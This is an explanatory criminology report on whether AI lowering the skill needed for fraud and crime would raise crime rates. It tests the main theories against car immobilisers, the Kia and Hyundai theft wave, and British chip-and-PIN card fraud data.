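# What criminology predicts about AI lowering the skill needed for fraud and crime

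## How criminologists explain changes in crime rates

Many kinds of fraud and hacking require technical work, such as writing a believable message in the victim's language, building a fake bank page or finding a weak point in a company's network. A would-be offender who cannot do that work has to learn it, pay someone else to do it or give up. A crime's skill barrier is the knowledge or ability a person must have or buy to commit that crime.

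AI systems can now do much of the skilled work involved in fraud and other crimes, or explain it to whoever asks, but crime won't necessarily rise as a result. Almost anyone can put a brick through a shop window, and few people do. Lowering the skill needed for a crime makes it more common only if lack of skill was stopping people. Fear of arrest, distaste, the lack of a trusted partner, and the difficulty of turning stolen data into money also deter people from many crimes. Criminologists had theories of why crime rates change long before AI, and these theories disagree about how much skill matters. Researchers can test them against past changes in the skill that crimes required, such as the introduction of car immobilisers and of websites that rent out cyberattacks.

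Crime can rise because more people offend or because offenders commit crimes more often. In *Studying Criminal Careers*, Blumstein and colleagues (1986) split the offending rate (crimes per head of population in a given period) into participation and frequency. Participation is the number of people who commit a crime in the period, which criminologists often express as a share of the population. Frequency is the number of attempts each active offender makes. Blumstein and colleagues separated the two because different influences may affect them and different authorities are responsible for them. Schools, social services and mental health workers can reduce participation, while the criminal justice system deals more with people who are already offending. The rate can also rise without a change in either if more attempts succeed.

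### Routine activity theory

In *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979), the American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson tried to explain why crime in the United States rose through much of the 1960s, when prosperity was widespread, and then rose more slowly in the 1970s, during recession and rising unemployment. If hardship drives people to crime, the increase should have been faster in the 1970s than in the 1960s.

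Cohen and Felson looked at offenders' surroundings rather than their motives. They argued that a predatory crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same time and place. A capable guardian is any person or system whose presence makes a crime less likely to succeed, such as a neighbour, a bank's fraud check or a spam filter. A target is more suitable if it is valuable, visible, accessible and easy to carry off.

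American life after the Second World War brought these conditions together more often. Women entered paid work in larger numbers, families moved to the suburbs and households bought more consumer goods. Houses stood empty during the day with expensive, lightweight goods inside. Burglary could therefore rise even if the number of people inclined to burgle did not. The theory appeals to people who study technology because it explains how a change made for other reasons can alter the crime rate without changing people's character.

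Criminologists apply this framework to online offending more often than any other, according to Collier and Hutchings in *Cybercrime*. The internet lets offenders reach victims they would never have met, and each activity that moves online exposes more people. The COVID-19 pandemic provided a rough test. While people stayed at home, property crime and violence fell, many types of cybercrime rose, and trade increased sharply on an online black market that researchers were following. But motivation may well have changed along with opportunity, since discussions on criminal forums in those months pointed to intense boredom and economic change.

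The theory also has critics. Collier and Hutchings report the criticism that much work in this tradition assumes technological determinism, in which a new technology reshapes society and individual choice, culture and community play little part. People who break rules online are often good at finding uses for a technology that its designers never considered, so their response to a new tool is hard to predict from the tool itself. Gökmen and Yılmaz (2026), in *Siber Suçların Rutin Aktiviteler Teorisi ile Açıklanabilirliği Üzerine Değerlendirme*, a Turkish assessment of how well the theory explains cybercrime, find that it has some explanatory value but handles anonymity and the lack of a shared place poorly. Unlike a burglar, who has to go to the house, a fraudster can reach a victim over any connection, and the victim may not read the message until a week later.

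### Offender resources

The more serious gap for this report is that Cohen and Felson took offenders' ability and inclination to commit crime for granted and focused on changes in their surroundings. This matters little for household burglary, which a great many adults could manage, but it leaves out most of the explanation for intrusions into company networks. Targets are everywhere and guardians are often absent, yet until recently most people who might have liked the proceeds had no idea how to begin.

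Ekblom and Tilley (2000) addressed this gap in *Going equipped*, arguing that offenders can exploit an opportunity only if they have the resources to do so. An unlocked server, for example, is an opportunity only for people who know how to exploit it. Criminologists had written a good deal about resources, but mainly to explain why people want to offend. Ekblom and Tilley asked which resources a crime requires, who has them, how they spread, and how social and technical change alters the supply.

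Resources in this sense include knowledge, skill, tools and weapons, as well as physical traits, temperament and the ability to keep one's nerve. An AI system clearly affects an offender's knowledge and skill, and it may itself be the tool. Its effect on nerve is much less obvious, because a novice with excellent instructions may still be frightened.

The Police Foundation's *Modes of prevention* proposes four broad ways to prevent crime, one of which is to make crime harder to commit by limiting access to "targets, tools, information and skills". By the same reasoning, giving more people those skills should cause some crime. How much depends on how many of them already wanted to offend and lacked only the skills.

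### Rational choice and crime scripts

*The Reasoning Criminal*, a 1986 collection edited by the British criminologists Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke, sets out the rational choice perspective on how offenders decide. In this view, an offender weighs the effort, risk and reward of a crime, usually in a hurry, with poor information and a strong pull towards whatever worked last time. Even poor decisions fit this account, as long as they respond to changes in the effort, risk or reward that the offender perceives.

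Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding crime displacement*, added that people choose between particular crimes, each with its own opportunities, drawbacks and benefits, which they called "choice-structuring properties". These include the likely takings, the chance of arrest, and the expertise, special knowledge, equipment and accomplices needed. Someone who rules out hacking because it seems to require years of study might choose differently if it no longer did. A tool that lowers the skill needed for a crime can therefore change how many people are willing to commit it, as well as how many are able.

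In *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, Cornish (1994) later broke the decision into steps, using the idea of a script from cognitive science. The standard example is a restaurant script, in which people know without thinking that they enter, wait for a table, order, eat, pay and leave. A crime script is the ordered series of steps in a crime, from preparation to getting away with the proceeds, along with its cast, props and locations. Unlike restaurant customers, offenders have to carry out their script among people who would stop them if they could.

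His main example is "ringing", the theft and disguise of cars for resale. After the theft, which is the first scene, the gang must conceal the car, disguise it, market it and dispose of it, and each of these scenes has a small script of its own. If each of the five scenes can be carried out in two ways, there are 32 possible routes to the same end, though Cornish expected only a few to work well enough to become routine. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American centre that publishes guides for police, has turned another of his scripts, for stealing a car to joyride, into a table that matches preventive measures to the stages of the crime. For example, it lists an immobiliser for when the thief tries to start the engine, and an attendant or barrier for when he tries to leave the car park.

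Two parts of Cornish's paper bear closely on AI, although the paper appeared decades before the question arose. One concerns how people acquire skill. Drawing on work in psychology, he distinguishes "knowing that" from "knowing how". Someone can collect facts about a procedure from many sources, but only practice lets them carry it out smoothly and cope with surprises. An AI system that explains a technique provides facts, so the learner still has to practise, whereas a system that carries out the technique makes practice unnecessary for that step. These two kinds of help could have very different effects on crime, and studies of AI do not always distinguish them.

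The other concerns recruitment. A crime script requires people who can perform its roles. When suitable people are scarce, an organiser can use the same ones more often or accept less capable people who are available. Experienced offenders may teach newcomers, and dividing up the work reduces the skill each participant needs. Criminals could therefore get around a skill barrier long before software helped them do so, by finding a friend who had the skill.

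The script idea has weaknesses. Cornish offered it "as a metaphor rather than a mechanism" and did not claim that offenders carry such lists in their heads. In *Rewriting the Script*, Ekblom and Gill (2015) support the approach but think its foundations in cognitive science were rather unclear, and too narrow for what researchers now do with it. The metaphor is enough for thinking about tools, because analysts who use it have to ask which step a tool helps with and what the offender has to do next.

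### Self-control and social learning

Some criminologists would say that all this overrates the offender. Gottfredson and Hirschi (1990) argue in *A General Theory of Crime* that criminality is essentially a lack of self-control. They define crime as force or fraud in pursuit of self-interest, and they see most of it as quick, easy and barely planned. It attracts people who act on impulse, like risk and prefer simple tasks. On this view, most people patient enough to plan a technical crime can also hold down a job. If Gottfredson and Hirschi are right, few offenders ever ran into a skill barrier, because they never attempted crimes that required skill.

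This view holds up better for online crime than one might expect. Collier and Hutchings report that cybercrime subcultures now rarely centre on serious technical skill. Most activity is petty fraud, stalking and harassment, or the repackaging of well-worn exploits into tools that anyone can use. Newcomers to these subcultures were never going to write their own software, so an AI system that offers to write it for them competes with tools that are already available.

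In response to the claim that crimes are simple, Cornish argued that practised offenders work from routine, which looks effortless from outside. Their preparation is also hard to see when it consists of driving around or spending time with friends. He suggested that researchers stop calling crimes or offenders "mindless" or "impulsive" until they knew more about how people commit crimes, including how often they fail. This is a fair reply about car thieves, but it does less to show that many other people were ready to steal cars and lacked only the method.

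Applied to AI, Gottfredson and Hirschi's 1990 theory predicts little effect from a tool that only teaches, because impatient people do not sit through lessons. A tool that does the tedious work itself could have a larger effect, because it makes complicated crimes quick and easy, like the crimes that the offenders in their theory commit. The size of the effect that the low-skill view implies therefore depends on how much effort AI still requires from the person using it.

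Social learning theory gives a different reason for doubt. The American sociologist Edwin Sutherland, who first stated it, held that people learn crime from others, picking up both the techniques and the motives and excuses that make it seem acceptable. Richard Cloward and Lloyd Ohlin made a related argument in 1960. Open Oregon's textbook chapter *Opportunity Theories* summarises their view as being that people differ in their access to "learning structures", which teach certain values and skills, and to "performance structures", which reward behaviour based on them. In this respect, becoming a criminal is like entering a trade, because it requires an introduction, somebody to learn from and a place to sell the product.

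On this view, would-be offenders have always been short of criminal contacts rather than information. A chatbot can explain how a fraud works, but it cannot vouch for a stranger to a money launderer. Forums and chat groups weaken this argument because they already provide a good deal of contact with offenders to people who know none in person. The theory allows that technology could let more people into crime, but it implies that technology that connects people should matter more than technology that informs them.

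### A formula for the number of crimes

These positions are easier to compare once they refer to the same quantities. For any one type of crime in a given period:

**crimes = people willing × share able to complete every step × attempts per able person × success per attempt**

"People willing" is the number of people who would commit the crime if they could, given the effort, risk and reward they expect. The "share able" is the fraction of them who can complete the whole script, by their own skill, with hired help or with a tool. The product of these two factors is participation, if everyone who is both willing and able tries at least once. "Attempts per able person" is frequency. "Success per attempt" is the fraction of attempts in which the offender gets what he wanted. Guardians have much of their effect on this last factor, which a better spam filter, for example, lowers. Cohen and Felson's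 account of the postwar United States holds the first two factors constant while the last two grow, as burglars find more empty houses and fewer people to interrupt them.

A tool that makes a crime easier affects different factors depending on who uses it. If it helps novices who wanted to offend but couldn't, it raises the share of willing people who are able to commit the crime. Experienced offenders already had the skill, so for them it raises the number of attempts they can make in a week or the proportion that succeed. The number of willing people may also grow if the crime now looks like less trouble. Because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the number of crimes, as long as the others stay the same.

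Often they do not stay put, and the usual reason is a bottleneck, the step in a crime script that limits how many crimes offenders can complete. Take a fraud with three steps: writing the message, getting past the bank's checks and cashing out, which means turning stolen data or access into money the offender can spend. Let *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ be the shares of willing people who can manage each step. Nobody completes the crime without managing all of them, so

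**share able ≤ the smallest of *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃**

A tool that lets everybody write the message raises *a*₁, the share of people who can write it, to 1. If cashing out was the rarest ability, the ceiling on the share of people able to complete all three steps does not change. If everyone who could not write the message also could not cash out, the tool adds nobody. If the three abilities are unrelated, the share able to complete all three steps is *a*₁ × *a*₂ × *a*₃, and the tool multiplies it by 1/*a*₁, which is a large gain when few people could write the message before. Real cases probably fall somewhere between, and a test of one step alone cannot show where.

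Bottlenecks can also limit the volume of crime. If offenders can find only so many bank accounts to receive stolen money, the supply of accounts caps the number of completed frauds, however many messages go out. In the formula, success per attempt falls as attempts rise, so their product stays the same. The limit may not last, because offenders can find other ways to carry out a scene, as Cornish's 32 routes illustrate, and a scarce service attracts new sellers.

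Newcomers may also be less motivated than existing offenders, since the people who most wanted to commit a crime had the strongest reason to learn how or to pay someone for help. People who start only once crime becomes easy may try it a few times and stop, which lowers both average attempts and average success. The number of offenders could then double while the number of crimes rises by much less.

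### Rival predictions

When a criminal tool becomes cheaper or easier to use, the theories point to different results.

Ekblom and Tilley's argument suggests that where people lacked the skill to commit a crime, lowering the skill needed would bring in new offenders, because more people would be able to commit it. These recruits may not come from other kinds of crime. Research finds that cybercriminals tend to differ from other offenders, and Collier and Hutchings think it unlikely that people who steal from homes will turn to more technically sophisticated methods. The skill barrier may partly explain that difference, in which case the difference would shrink as the barrier fell.

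If AI lowers the skill needed for a crime but offenders still need contacts, nerve and a way to cash out, people who already have these will use AI to commit more of the same crimes. Cornish describes a short-handed gang whose members have to take on extra roles. Such a gang can give some of those roles to software.

Saturation is the point at which more offenders or attempts mostly reduce the return to each. Victims have limited money, and they grow wary after repeated suspicious messages. Guardians also adapt. Safe-makers and safe-crackers each improved their methods in response to the other, and banks and filters soon detect a technique that everybody uses.

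Displacement is a change in where, when, how or against whom offenders act, after one crime becomes harder or another becomes easier. Barnes describes an older, "hydraulic" view that offenders are almost compelled to offend, and nearly always turn to another crime when one is blocked. This view implies that when a crime gets easier, the extra offences replace other kinds of crime and the total hardly changes. Rational choice theorists dispute this. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Don't be discouraged by the displacement doomsters* points out that bank robbers aren't trying to reach a fixed income, and would commit more robberies if robbery became easy and fewer if it became hard. Hesseling's research review, *Displacement*, adds that offenders are most likely to move to targets they know, or to crimes that resemble the one they gave up in the features that shape offenders' choices.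 The introduction of chip cards provides some evidence of how often offenders do move.

The low-skill and social-learning views predict little change in crime rates, at least from tools that only provide information. Little change is also likely whenever cheap kits or paid services had removed the skill barrier before the new tool arrived.

| Prediction | Number of offenders | Attempts per offender | Return per attempt | Other crimes |
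|---|---|---|---|---|
| More entrants | Rises, with many first-timers | Flat or lower | Flat or lower | Little affected |
| More output from existing offenders | Flat | Rises | Flat or higher | Little affected |
| Saturation | Flat or rising | Flat or rising | Falls | Little affected |
| Displacement | Rises for the easier crime | Rises for the easier crime | Varies | Fall as offenders leave them |
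| Little change | Flat | Flat | Flat | Little affected |

Several of these can happen at once or in sequence. For example, a rush of new offenders may lead to saturation, after which many of them leave. A count of crimes alone can't show whether more people are offending or each offender is committing more crimes, because both raise the count. Telling them apart requires records that follow individual offenders, such as arrest histories, forum accounts or the customer database of a criminal service.

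Measured crime rates can also change because of what is counted. Collier and Hutchings recount that the measured crime rate in England and Wales doubled when the crime survey first included fraud and computer misuse in 2016, although these offences were already happening. The survey still covers only individuals who know they have been victimised, so it misses attacks on companies and public bodies, as well as fraud that victims never noticed.

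## Car theft: what happened when stealing got harder and then easier

Most owners report a stolen car to the police, so car theft statistics lack many of the counting problems found in fraud statistics. Car theft is also a useful case because the skill it requires rose and then fell. From the late 1980s, manufacturers began fitting a device that blocked the usual way of starting a car without its key. Then, from about 2020, online videos showed Americans that millions of recent Kias and Hyundais lacked the device and that almost anyone could steal them. If lack of skill was holding people back, theft should have fallen after the first change and risen after the second.

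### The engine immobiliser

An engine immobiliser is an electronic lock that keeps a car from starting unless it receives the right code from the key. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998, and many carmakers were fitting them before then. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

Two Dutch economists, van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used the rule as a natural experiment, a change from outside that separates people or things into groups much as a trial would. Simply comparing new cars with old ones would mislead, because a car's risk of theft depends on its age, and theft was changing across the whole country anyway. They therefore chose 24 models that were on sale both before and after the device became standard, and obtained Dutch records of every car stolen from 1995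 to 2008. For each model, age and calendar year they worked out the theft rate, and then estimated:

**ln(theft rate) = β × immobiliser + effects of calendar year, car age, model and year of manufacture**

Here β is the effect of the immobiliser after the other terms account for everything else that varies with the year, the age or the model. Van Ours and Vollaard could separate this effect from that of being built in a particular year because different models received the device in different years between 1995 and 1998.

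*The engine immobiliser* (2016), the published version of the study, estimates a net reduction in car theft of 40%. The estimate was at least 60% before accounting for displacement, so thieves who switched to older, unprotected cars cancelled about a third of the benefit. The 2013 version gave higher figures, 72% before displacement and 46% after, but these came from reading logarithmic coefficients as percentages, which exaggerates large falls. For example, a coefficient of −0.72 is a fall of about 51%.

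Displacement seems to have increased theft of older cars by roughly a quarter, though the estimate is imprecise. This effect should have faded as owners scrapped those cars. Van Ours and Vollaard also looked at motorcycle theft, which seemed the most likely alternative for car thieves, and found that it had been falling since at least 1995.

The fall in theft was about twice as large for small, inexpensive models as for larger ones, and for executive cars it was too small to distinguish from zero. Police investigators similarly said that the device mainly stopped people who wanted a joyride or a way home after a night out. Professionals, who steal cars to sell them whole or for parts, had more reason to persist. About ten years after the device became standard, some found a way to defeat the electronics, but the method required preparation and technical knowledge that occasional thieves did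 not have.

The immobiliser therefore raised the skill needed to steal a car without making theft impossible. Thieves who could not defeat it were left with slower and riskier methods, so the Dutch figures do not measure the effect of skill alone.

Immobilisers also appear to have reduced car theft in the United States. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) compared General Motors models that received immobilisers from 1986 onwards with similar American models that did not. Between 1983–88 and 1992–95, annual thefts of new cars per 1,000 built fell from 9.5 to 2.1 for the models with immobilisers and from 4.5 to 4.3 for the others. The paper also summarises a review of international research in which 15 of 16 studies found that immobilisers had reduced theft. The falls were mostly larger for thefts in which the police later recovered the car. Recovery suggests that the thief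 took the car to drive it rather than to sell it.

Researchers disagree about how much of the wider fall in car theft immobilisers explain. Farrell thinks they explain all of it, and that the Dutch estimate is too low because the study left out luxury and sports cars and started when a fifth of Dutch cars already had immobilisers. Some British and Australian researchers attribute only about half of the fall in their countries to the device. The American case also seems to count against Farrell's view, since van Ours and Vollaard estimate that only about a third of cars on US roads had an immobiliser twenty years after its introduction. He replies that General Motors put the device in the models thieves stole most, so a small share of the fleet accounted for a large share of the thefts. That is plausible for the early 1990s, and his comparison of matched models is strong evidence about those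 models, but it is weaker evidence about a national trend that lasted three decades.

### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

The United States never made immobilisers compulsory. Most manufacturers fitted them anyway, but Hyundai and Kia lagged behind. Immobilisers were standard on 26% of the two companies' 2015 vehicle lines, compared with 96% of other manufacturers', according to *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses associated with the anti-theft software* (2025), a Highway Loss Data Institute bulletin based on American insurance claims.

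For years this made little difference. Until 2020, theft claims for Hyundais and Kias from model year 2011 onwards stayed close to the national average. They began to climb in mid-2020 and peaked in mid-2023. At the worst points, owners of the most vulnerable cars made more than 37 claims a year per 1,000 insured vehicles, while the average across all makes stayed below three. These cars had been just as easy to steal in 2018, but fewer people knew about it and wanted to try then.

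The thefts spread from Milwaukee, Wisconsin. In its first bulletin on the problem, the Highway Loss Data Institute (2021) estimated that theft claims for the two makes were over 30 times higher in Wisconsin in 2021 than in 2019, and over 10 times higher in Colorado. Milwaukee's police counted 132% more car thefts of all kinds in 2021 than in 2020, according to Wisconsin Law Journal's *‘Kia Boyz’ unaware of serious penalties that can result from joyriding* (2022). USAFacts, citing a police alert, reported that the two makes' share of stolen cars in Los Angeles rose from 13% in 2021 to 20% in 2022. The crime analyst Jeff Asher examined 33 police agencies with detailed public data. Of these, 28 recorded more car thefts in the second half of 2022, after a widely viewed TikTok video, than in the first half, according to a summary of his work by the NCJA, an American criminal justice association.

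Part of this rise had nothing to do with the videos, because car theft was growing across the United States during the pandemic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) found that thefts of most of the commonly stolen models in Philadelphia doubled between 2019 and 2022. But thefts of Hyundais there grew by more than 400% over the same period, and thefts of Kias by more than 700%.

Rollins (2024) found that, nationwide, thefts of the vulnerable Kias and Hyundais rose by over 600% relative to thefts of other makes in the 15 months after the method spread online. That figure could overstate the increase in car theft, because a thief who switches from a Toyota to a Kia widens the gap without adding a theft. Rollins therefore also compared cities by how closely their residents were connected to Milwaukee through social networks. The more connected cities had 55% more thefts of the vulnerable models,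 and he concludes that the videos caused a large net increase in car theft.

Canada offers a rougher comparison. Canadians could watch the same videos, but knowing the method was of little use on cars with immobilisers, which their government requires. Global News reported that the trend was less of a concern there.

The videos were probably not the only way people learned the method. *Multi-Scale Spatio-Temporal Exploratory Analysis of Urban Vehicle Theft* (2026) cites research finding that the wave of thefts in Los Angeles began before the social media trend became widely known. Thieves may have taught each other first, and the videos may then have spread the method to people who knew no thieves. The study's data also suggests that thieves chose cars that were easy to steal. Cars from model years 2011 to 2021, most of which lacked a standard immobiliser, made up 94% of the Kias and Hyundais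 stolen in 2021 and 2022, up from 80.5% in 2019.

### Who the new thieves were

Children made up over half of those caught stealing cars in Milwaukee, according to *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025). The "Kia Boys", the group that gave the trend its name, were mostly boys under 18 who took cars to drive them recklessly. KSFR's *Trending Social Media Teaching Youth Car Theft Skills* (2024) describes a 15-year-old who told police he had learned to steal cars through Instagram. He had taken a car that detectives were watching, and children aged 5 and 10 had been riding in it.

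Arrests may exaggerate how many thieves were young. Police departments in a dozen cities linked the trend to a rise in juvenile arrests, but criminologists told Fortune (2023) that inexperienced teenagers are more likely to be caught than experienced adults. The arrest figures also don't show how many of these teenagers would have stolen some other car. Teenagers were already willing to steal cars when it was easy. Several years before the videos, the Tampa Bay Times' *HOT WHEELS* found that 62% of people arrested for car theft in Pinellas County, Florida, where many drivers left their cars unlocked, were under 18.

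Insurance claims also do not separate participation from frequency. A thousand extra thefts could mean that a thousand beginners took one car each or that fifty teenagers took twenty each. Many of the thieves were probably beginners, because those arrested were young and the thefts spread through social connections. A count of first-time offenders would be better evidence, but there is none in the studies of the wave.

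Money seems to have mattered less than excitement. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the videos became a challenge in which teenagers filmed their thefts and some timed themselves. In St. Louis, the criminologist Richard Rosenfeld told the Riverfront Times that he believed few, if any, workshops for breaking up stolen cars remained in the city. Thieves often used a car in another crime and then abandoned it, so some of the stolen cars helped them make money without being sold.

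### Why joyriding could grow so fast

Joyriding has a short crime script. The thief finds a car, gets in, starts it, drives it and leaves it somewhere. Cornish's car-ringing gang also has to conceal the car, disguise it and find a buyer. Joyriders don't need a buyer or false papers, but ringers do, and teaching a thousand teenagers to start a Kia doesn't give them either.

In the bottleneck formula, starting the car was the rarest ability in the script, and almost everyone who wanted to joyride could do the rest. Suppose one in twenty teenagers who want to take a car can start one, and all twenty can do everything else. Teaching the other nineteen to start a car makes the number of people able to commit the crime twenty times larger. If the crime also required finding a buyer, and only one in ten could do that, then at most a tenth of those willing could commit it, however many learned to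 start a car. An increase as large as Wisconsin's would be hard to explain if the crime had required another scarce ability.

Joyriding also remained rewarding as the number of thieves grew. People who steal cars for parts compete for buyers, so each eventually earns less as more thieves join in, but one teenager's joyride does not make the next one less exciting, and an online audience may make it more exciting. The supply of targets was not much of a limit either, since the Highway Loss Data Institute's database held about 6.5 million cars eligible for the repair that manufacturers later offered.

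These thefts complicate the prediction, drawn from Gottfredson and Hirschi's theory, that a tool which only teaches will have little effect, because the videos only taught and theft rose enormously. But the lesson was very short, and joyriding is the quick, barely planned kind of crime their theory describes. Cornish's distinction between knowing facts and having practised skill also mattered much less than usual, because the crime was so simple.

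Social learning theory explains the episode better than the idea that people had simply lacked information. The videos taught a technique, but they also gave teenagers a reason to use it and showed that other teenagers approved, and the method spread more where people had ties to Milwaukee. Rollins's estimate combines all of these influences, so it cannot show how much theft would have risen if the same instructions had circulated without the challenge.

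### The software fix

In February 2023 Hyundai and Kia began offering owners free software that prevents a car locked with its key fob from starting without a key in the ignition. The companies told the Highway Loss Data Institute which cars were eligible and which had received the software. The institute's analysts compared claims for the two groups in 2023 and 2024, allowing for differences in model, location, and the driver's age, sex and marital status.

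Upgraded cars had 46% fewer theft claims than cars without the upgrade, and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle. An earlier analysis, reported in IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024), found a reduction in theft of more than half. However, owners were not assigned to the two groups at random, and those who booked an upgrade may also have parked more carefully, which the analysis could not account for.

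Vandalism claims were 50% higher for the upgraded cars, probably because thieves damaged the cars before finding out that they could not start them. If so, some thieves were still trying, and the software made attempts less likely to succeed before it made them less common.

By the end of 2024, only about 40% of eligible cars had received the upgrade, but thefts of the others had fallen too. Claims across all eligible cars had fallen about 70% from their peak, and the gap between upgraded and other cars had narrowed. The Highway Loss Data Institute suggests that the upgrade and greater public awareness deterred attempts even on unprotected cars. Upgraded cars carry a window sticker, but a thief still can't be sure which cars have the software. The pattern would have been much the same if thieves had grown bored with the craze, which was two years old.

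National figures show little sign that thieves switched to other makes. ConsumerAffairs' *Car thefts down in U.S. as automakers strengthen anti-theft measures* reports a record 1.02 million vehicle thefts in 2023 and 850,708 in 2024. Hyundais and Kias made up 21% of thefts in 2023, 16% in 2024 and 14% in 2025, according to Carrier Management (2026). By these figures, thefts of Hyundais and Kias fell by about 78,000 in 2024, and thefts of all other vehicles fell by about 91,000. A general fall in car theft may have hidden some switching.

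Removing the instructions worked less well than repairing the cars. Asher found that the TikTok video was online for less than two weeks. Hyundai worked with platforms to take down others, but new videos kept appearing and more thefts followed. Once many people know a simple method, they can pass it on without the original source.

### How far this applies to AI

The car cases are good evidence that lack of skill can keep many people from committing a crime, including many who are young and only mildly motivated. They also show that these people give up when a crime becomes harder and join in when it becomes easier. Three features of the Kia and Hyundai thefts make it risky to expect the same from AI.

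The cars were easy to recognise and their flaw didn't change, so one set of instructions worked for years on millions of nearly identical vehicles. Owners could do little until the manufacturer acted. Fraud and hacking usually involve varied targets and defences that change. A bank can alter its checks for every customer at once, so a method that many offenders share may soon stop working. An AI system, unlike a video, could adapt its advice when the first attempt fails. The car thefts probably overstate how long a single trick would benefit offenders in fraud or hacking, and they aren't evidence about the effects of a tool that keeps finding new tricks.

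Car thieves also had to stand next to the car, usually in their own city, and could drive only one at a time. Someone committing fraud online can reach thousands of strangers and may run less risk of arrest, so a fall in the skill barrier could raise the frequency of offending far more than it did for car theft. But much of the appeal of joyriding seems to have come from company and an audience, which an online offender working alone doesn't have.

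The method also spread through video feeds, which showed it to teenagers who had never thought of looking for it and made it look fun. A chatbot mostly answers people who have already decided to ask. It can make more willing people able to commit a crime, but it has less opportunity to make people willing. The relative increase of over 600% that Rollins measured is therefore a poor guide to the effect of instructions alone, and is probably too high even for a crime as simple as joyriding.

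In most frauds, the offender also has to collect and launder the money, an obstacle joyriders never faced. The online crimes most like joyriding are those that reward the offender as soon as the technical step works, such as harassing someone with a faked image or knocking a rival's gaming server offline.

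## Chip cards: whether offenders move when one crime becomes harder

Dutch car thieves who could not defeat an immobiliser could look for an older car nearby. Moving to another country or another kind of crime takes more effort. Payment cards offer a test of whether offenders will make that effort. When banks replaced magnetic stripes with chips, they blocked one common fraud almost completely but left other frauds possible.

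A magnetic stripe holds the same data at every purchase, so criminals could read it with a cheap device and copy it onto a counterfeit card. A chip generates a new value for each transaction, which makes copied data useless at a terminal that checks the chip. British banks also replaced signatures with PINs, so a stolen card was less useful to a thief who did not know the PIN. Chips and PINs did little to protect remote purchases, in which the buyer gives the card details online, by phone or by post.

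### What happened to British card fraud

The British changeover gathered pace in 2004 and was nearly complete by August 2006, as King (2012) recounts in *Chip-and-PIN*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Annual losses on British cards since then have been:

| Year | Counterfeit cards | Remote purchases | All card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | about £130m | £150.8m | £504m |
| 2007 | £144.3m | £290.5m | £535.2m |
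| 2008 | about £170m | £328.4m | £609.9m |
| 2010 | £47.6m | about £226m | £365.2m |
| 2016 | £36.9m | £432.3m | £618.1m |
| 2018 | £16.3m | £506.4m | £671.4m |
| 2023 | £4.7m | £360.5m | £551.3m |
| 2025 | £4.7m | £423.5m | £594.9m |

The figures from 2016 onwards come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the banks' trade association. The 2010 figures come from King's later paper, *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (2019) (EMV is the technical standard for chip cards). Earlier figures originated with APACS, the British payments association at the time, and appear in sources including Fashion Capital's *Fraud the Facts 2008* (2008) and Electronic Payments International. "About" marks amounts calculated from published percentages.

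Counterfeiting rose in 2007 and 2008, after nearly every British shop had switched to chips, because the new cards still carried a magnetic stripe that criminals could copy and use in countries without chips. Fraud abroad on British cards grew by 77% in 2007, to £207.6m, with the largest amount in the United States. Within Britain, counterfeit fraud fell from £46m in 2006 to £17m in 2010. This is the clearest example of displacement in the British figures, since the crime and the stolen data stayed the same and only the place of use changed. Ordinary growth in spending abroad is unlikely to explain a 77% rise in one year. Losses abroad began to fall in 2009 as more countries introduced chips.

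Something similar happened within Australia, where shops had to adopt chips two or three years before cash machines did. King reports that counterfeit losses rose in between, then fell sharply in 2017, just after the deadline for cash machines. Neither move required much new skill, because someone who could already copy a stripe needed only a machine that still accepted it, or a contact in a country with many such machines.

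Thieves also found a less technical way round the PIN. Losses on lost and stolen cards fell by 61% between 2004 and 2010 but have since more than doubled, to £109.8m in 2025. UK Finance attributes much of this fraud to methods such as distracting people at cash machines, sometimes after watching them enter the PIN. Banks have also issued more cards, which gives thieves more to steal.

Criminals took less from each remote fraud in 2025 than in 2016 but committed more of them, so total losses hardly changed. The number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, while the average loss fell from £300 to £132. Banks now ask for one-time passcodes, which criminals have to trick customers into revealing, and UK Finance credits these checks with reducing the average loss. The newest figures, for the first half of 2026, do not separate remote purchases. Cases of all unauthorised fraud, nearly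 all of it on cards, were down 17% on a year earlier and losses were down 2%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

The benefit of chip cards depends on whether one counts gross or net change. Gross change is the fall in the targeted crimes. Net change also includes any crime that moved elsewhere and any fall in crimes that were not targeted. Between 2004 and 2010, annual losses from counterfeit, lost and stolen cards fell by about £150m, while losses from remote purchases rose by about £76m. If chips caused all of that rise, displacement cancelled about half of the gross benefit. The same calculation for 2004 to 2008 gives a large net increase in fraud, because remote losses had more than doubled by then and counterfeiting abroad was still growing.

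### Why growth in remote fraud does not prove displacement

Both sums assume that remote fraud would have stayed level without chips, which is unlikely because online shopping was growing so quickly. Losses from remote purchases rose by 243% between 2001 and 2008, but the value of online shopping rose by 524%, from £6.6bn to £41.2bn, according to The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*. Losses per pound spent online therefore fell by roughly 45%, though the losses include phone and postal orders and the sales do not. Remote fraud also rose by 24% in 2004, before most British shoppers had used a chip, according to APACS.

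A falling rate does not rule out displacement either, because the rate might have fallen further if no counterfeiters had moved to remote fraud. King found that remote losses in France grew faster than remote sales after the country adopted chip and PIN, so growth in remote shopping cannot explain the whole increase. But French bank cards had carried an older kind of chip since 1992, so it is harder to attribute a rise after 2004 to the new chip.

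It helps to split the losses in two:

**remote losses = remote spending × losses per pound of remote spending**

Growth in online shopping raises remote spending, while displacement raises fraud losses per pound of that spending. To separate the two, an analyst could track losses per pound in places that adopted chips at different dates, much as van Ours and Vollaard tracked car models that received immobilisers in different years. If chips push criminals into remote fraud, losses per pound should rise in each place soon after it adopts chips, relative to places that made no change that year.

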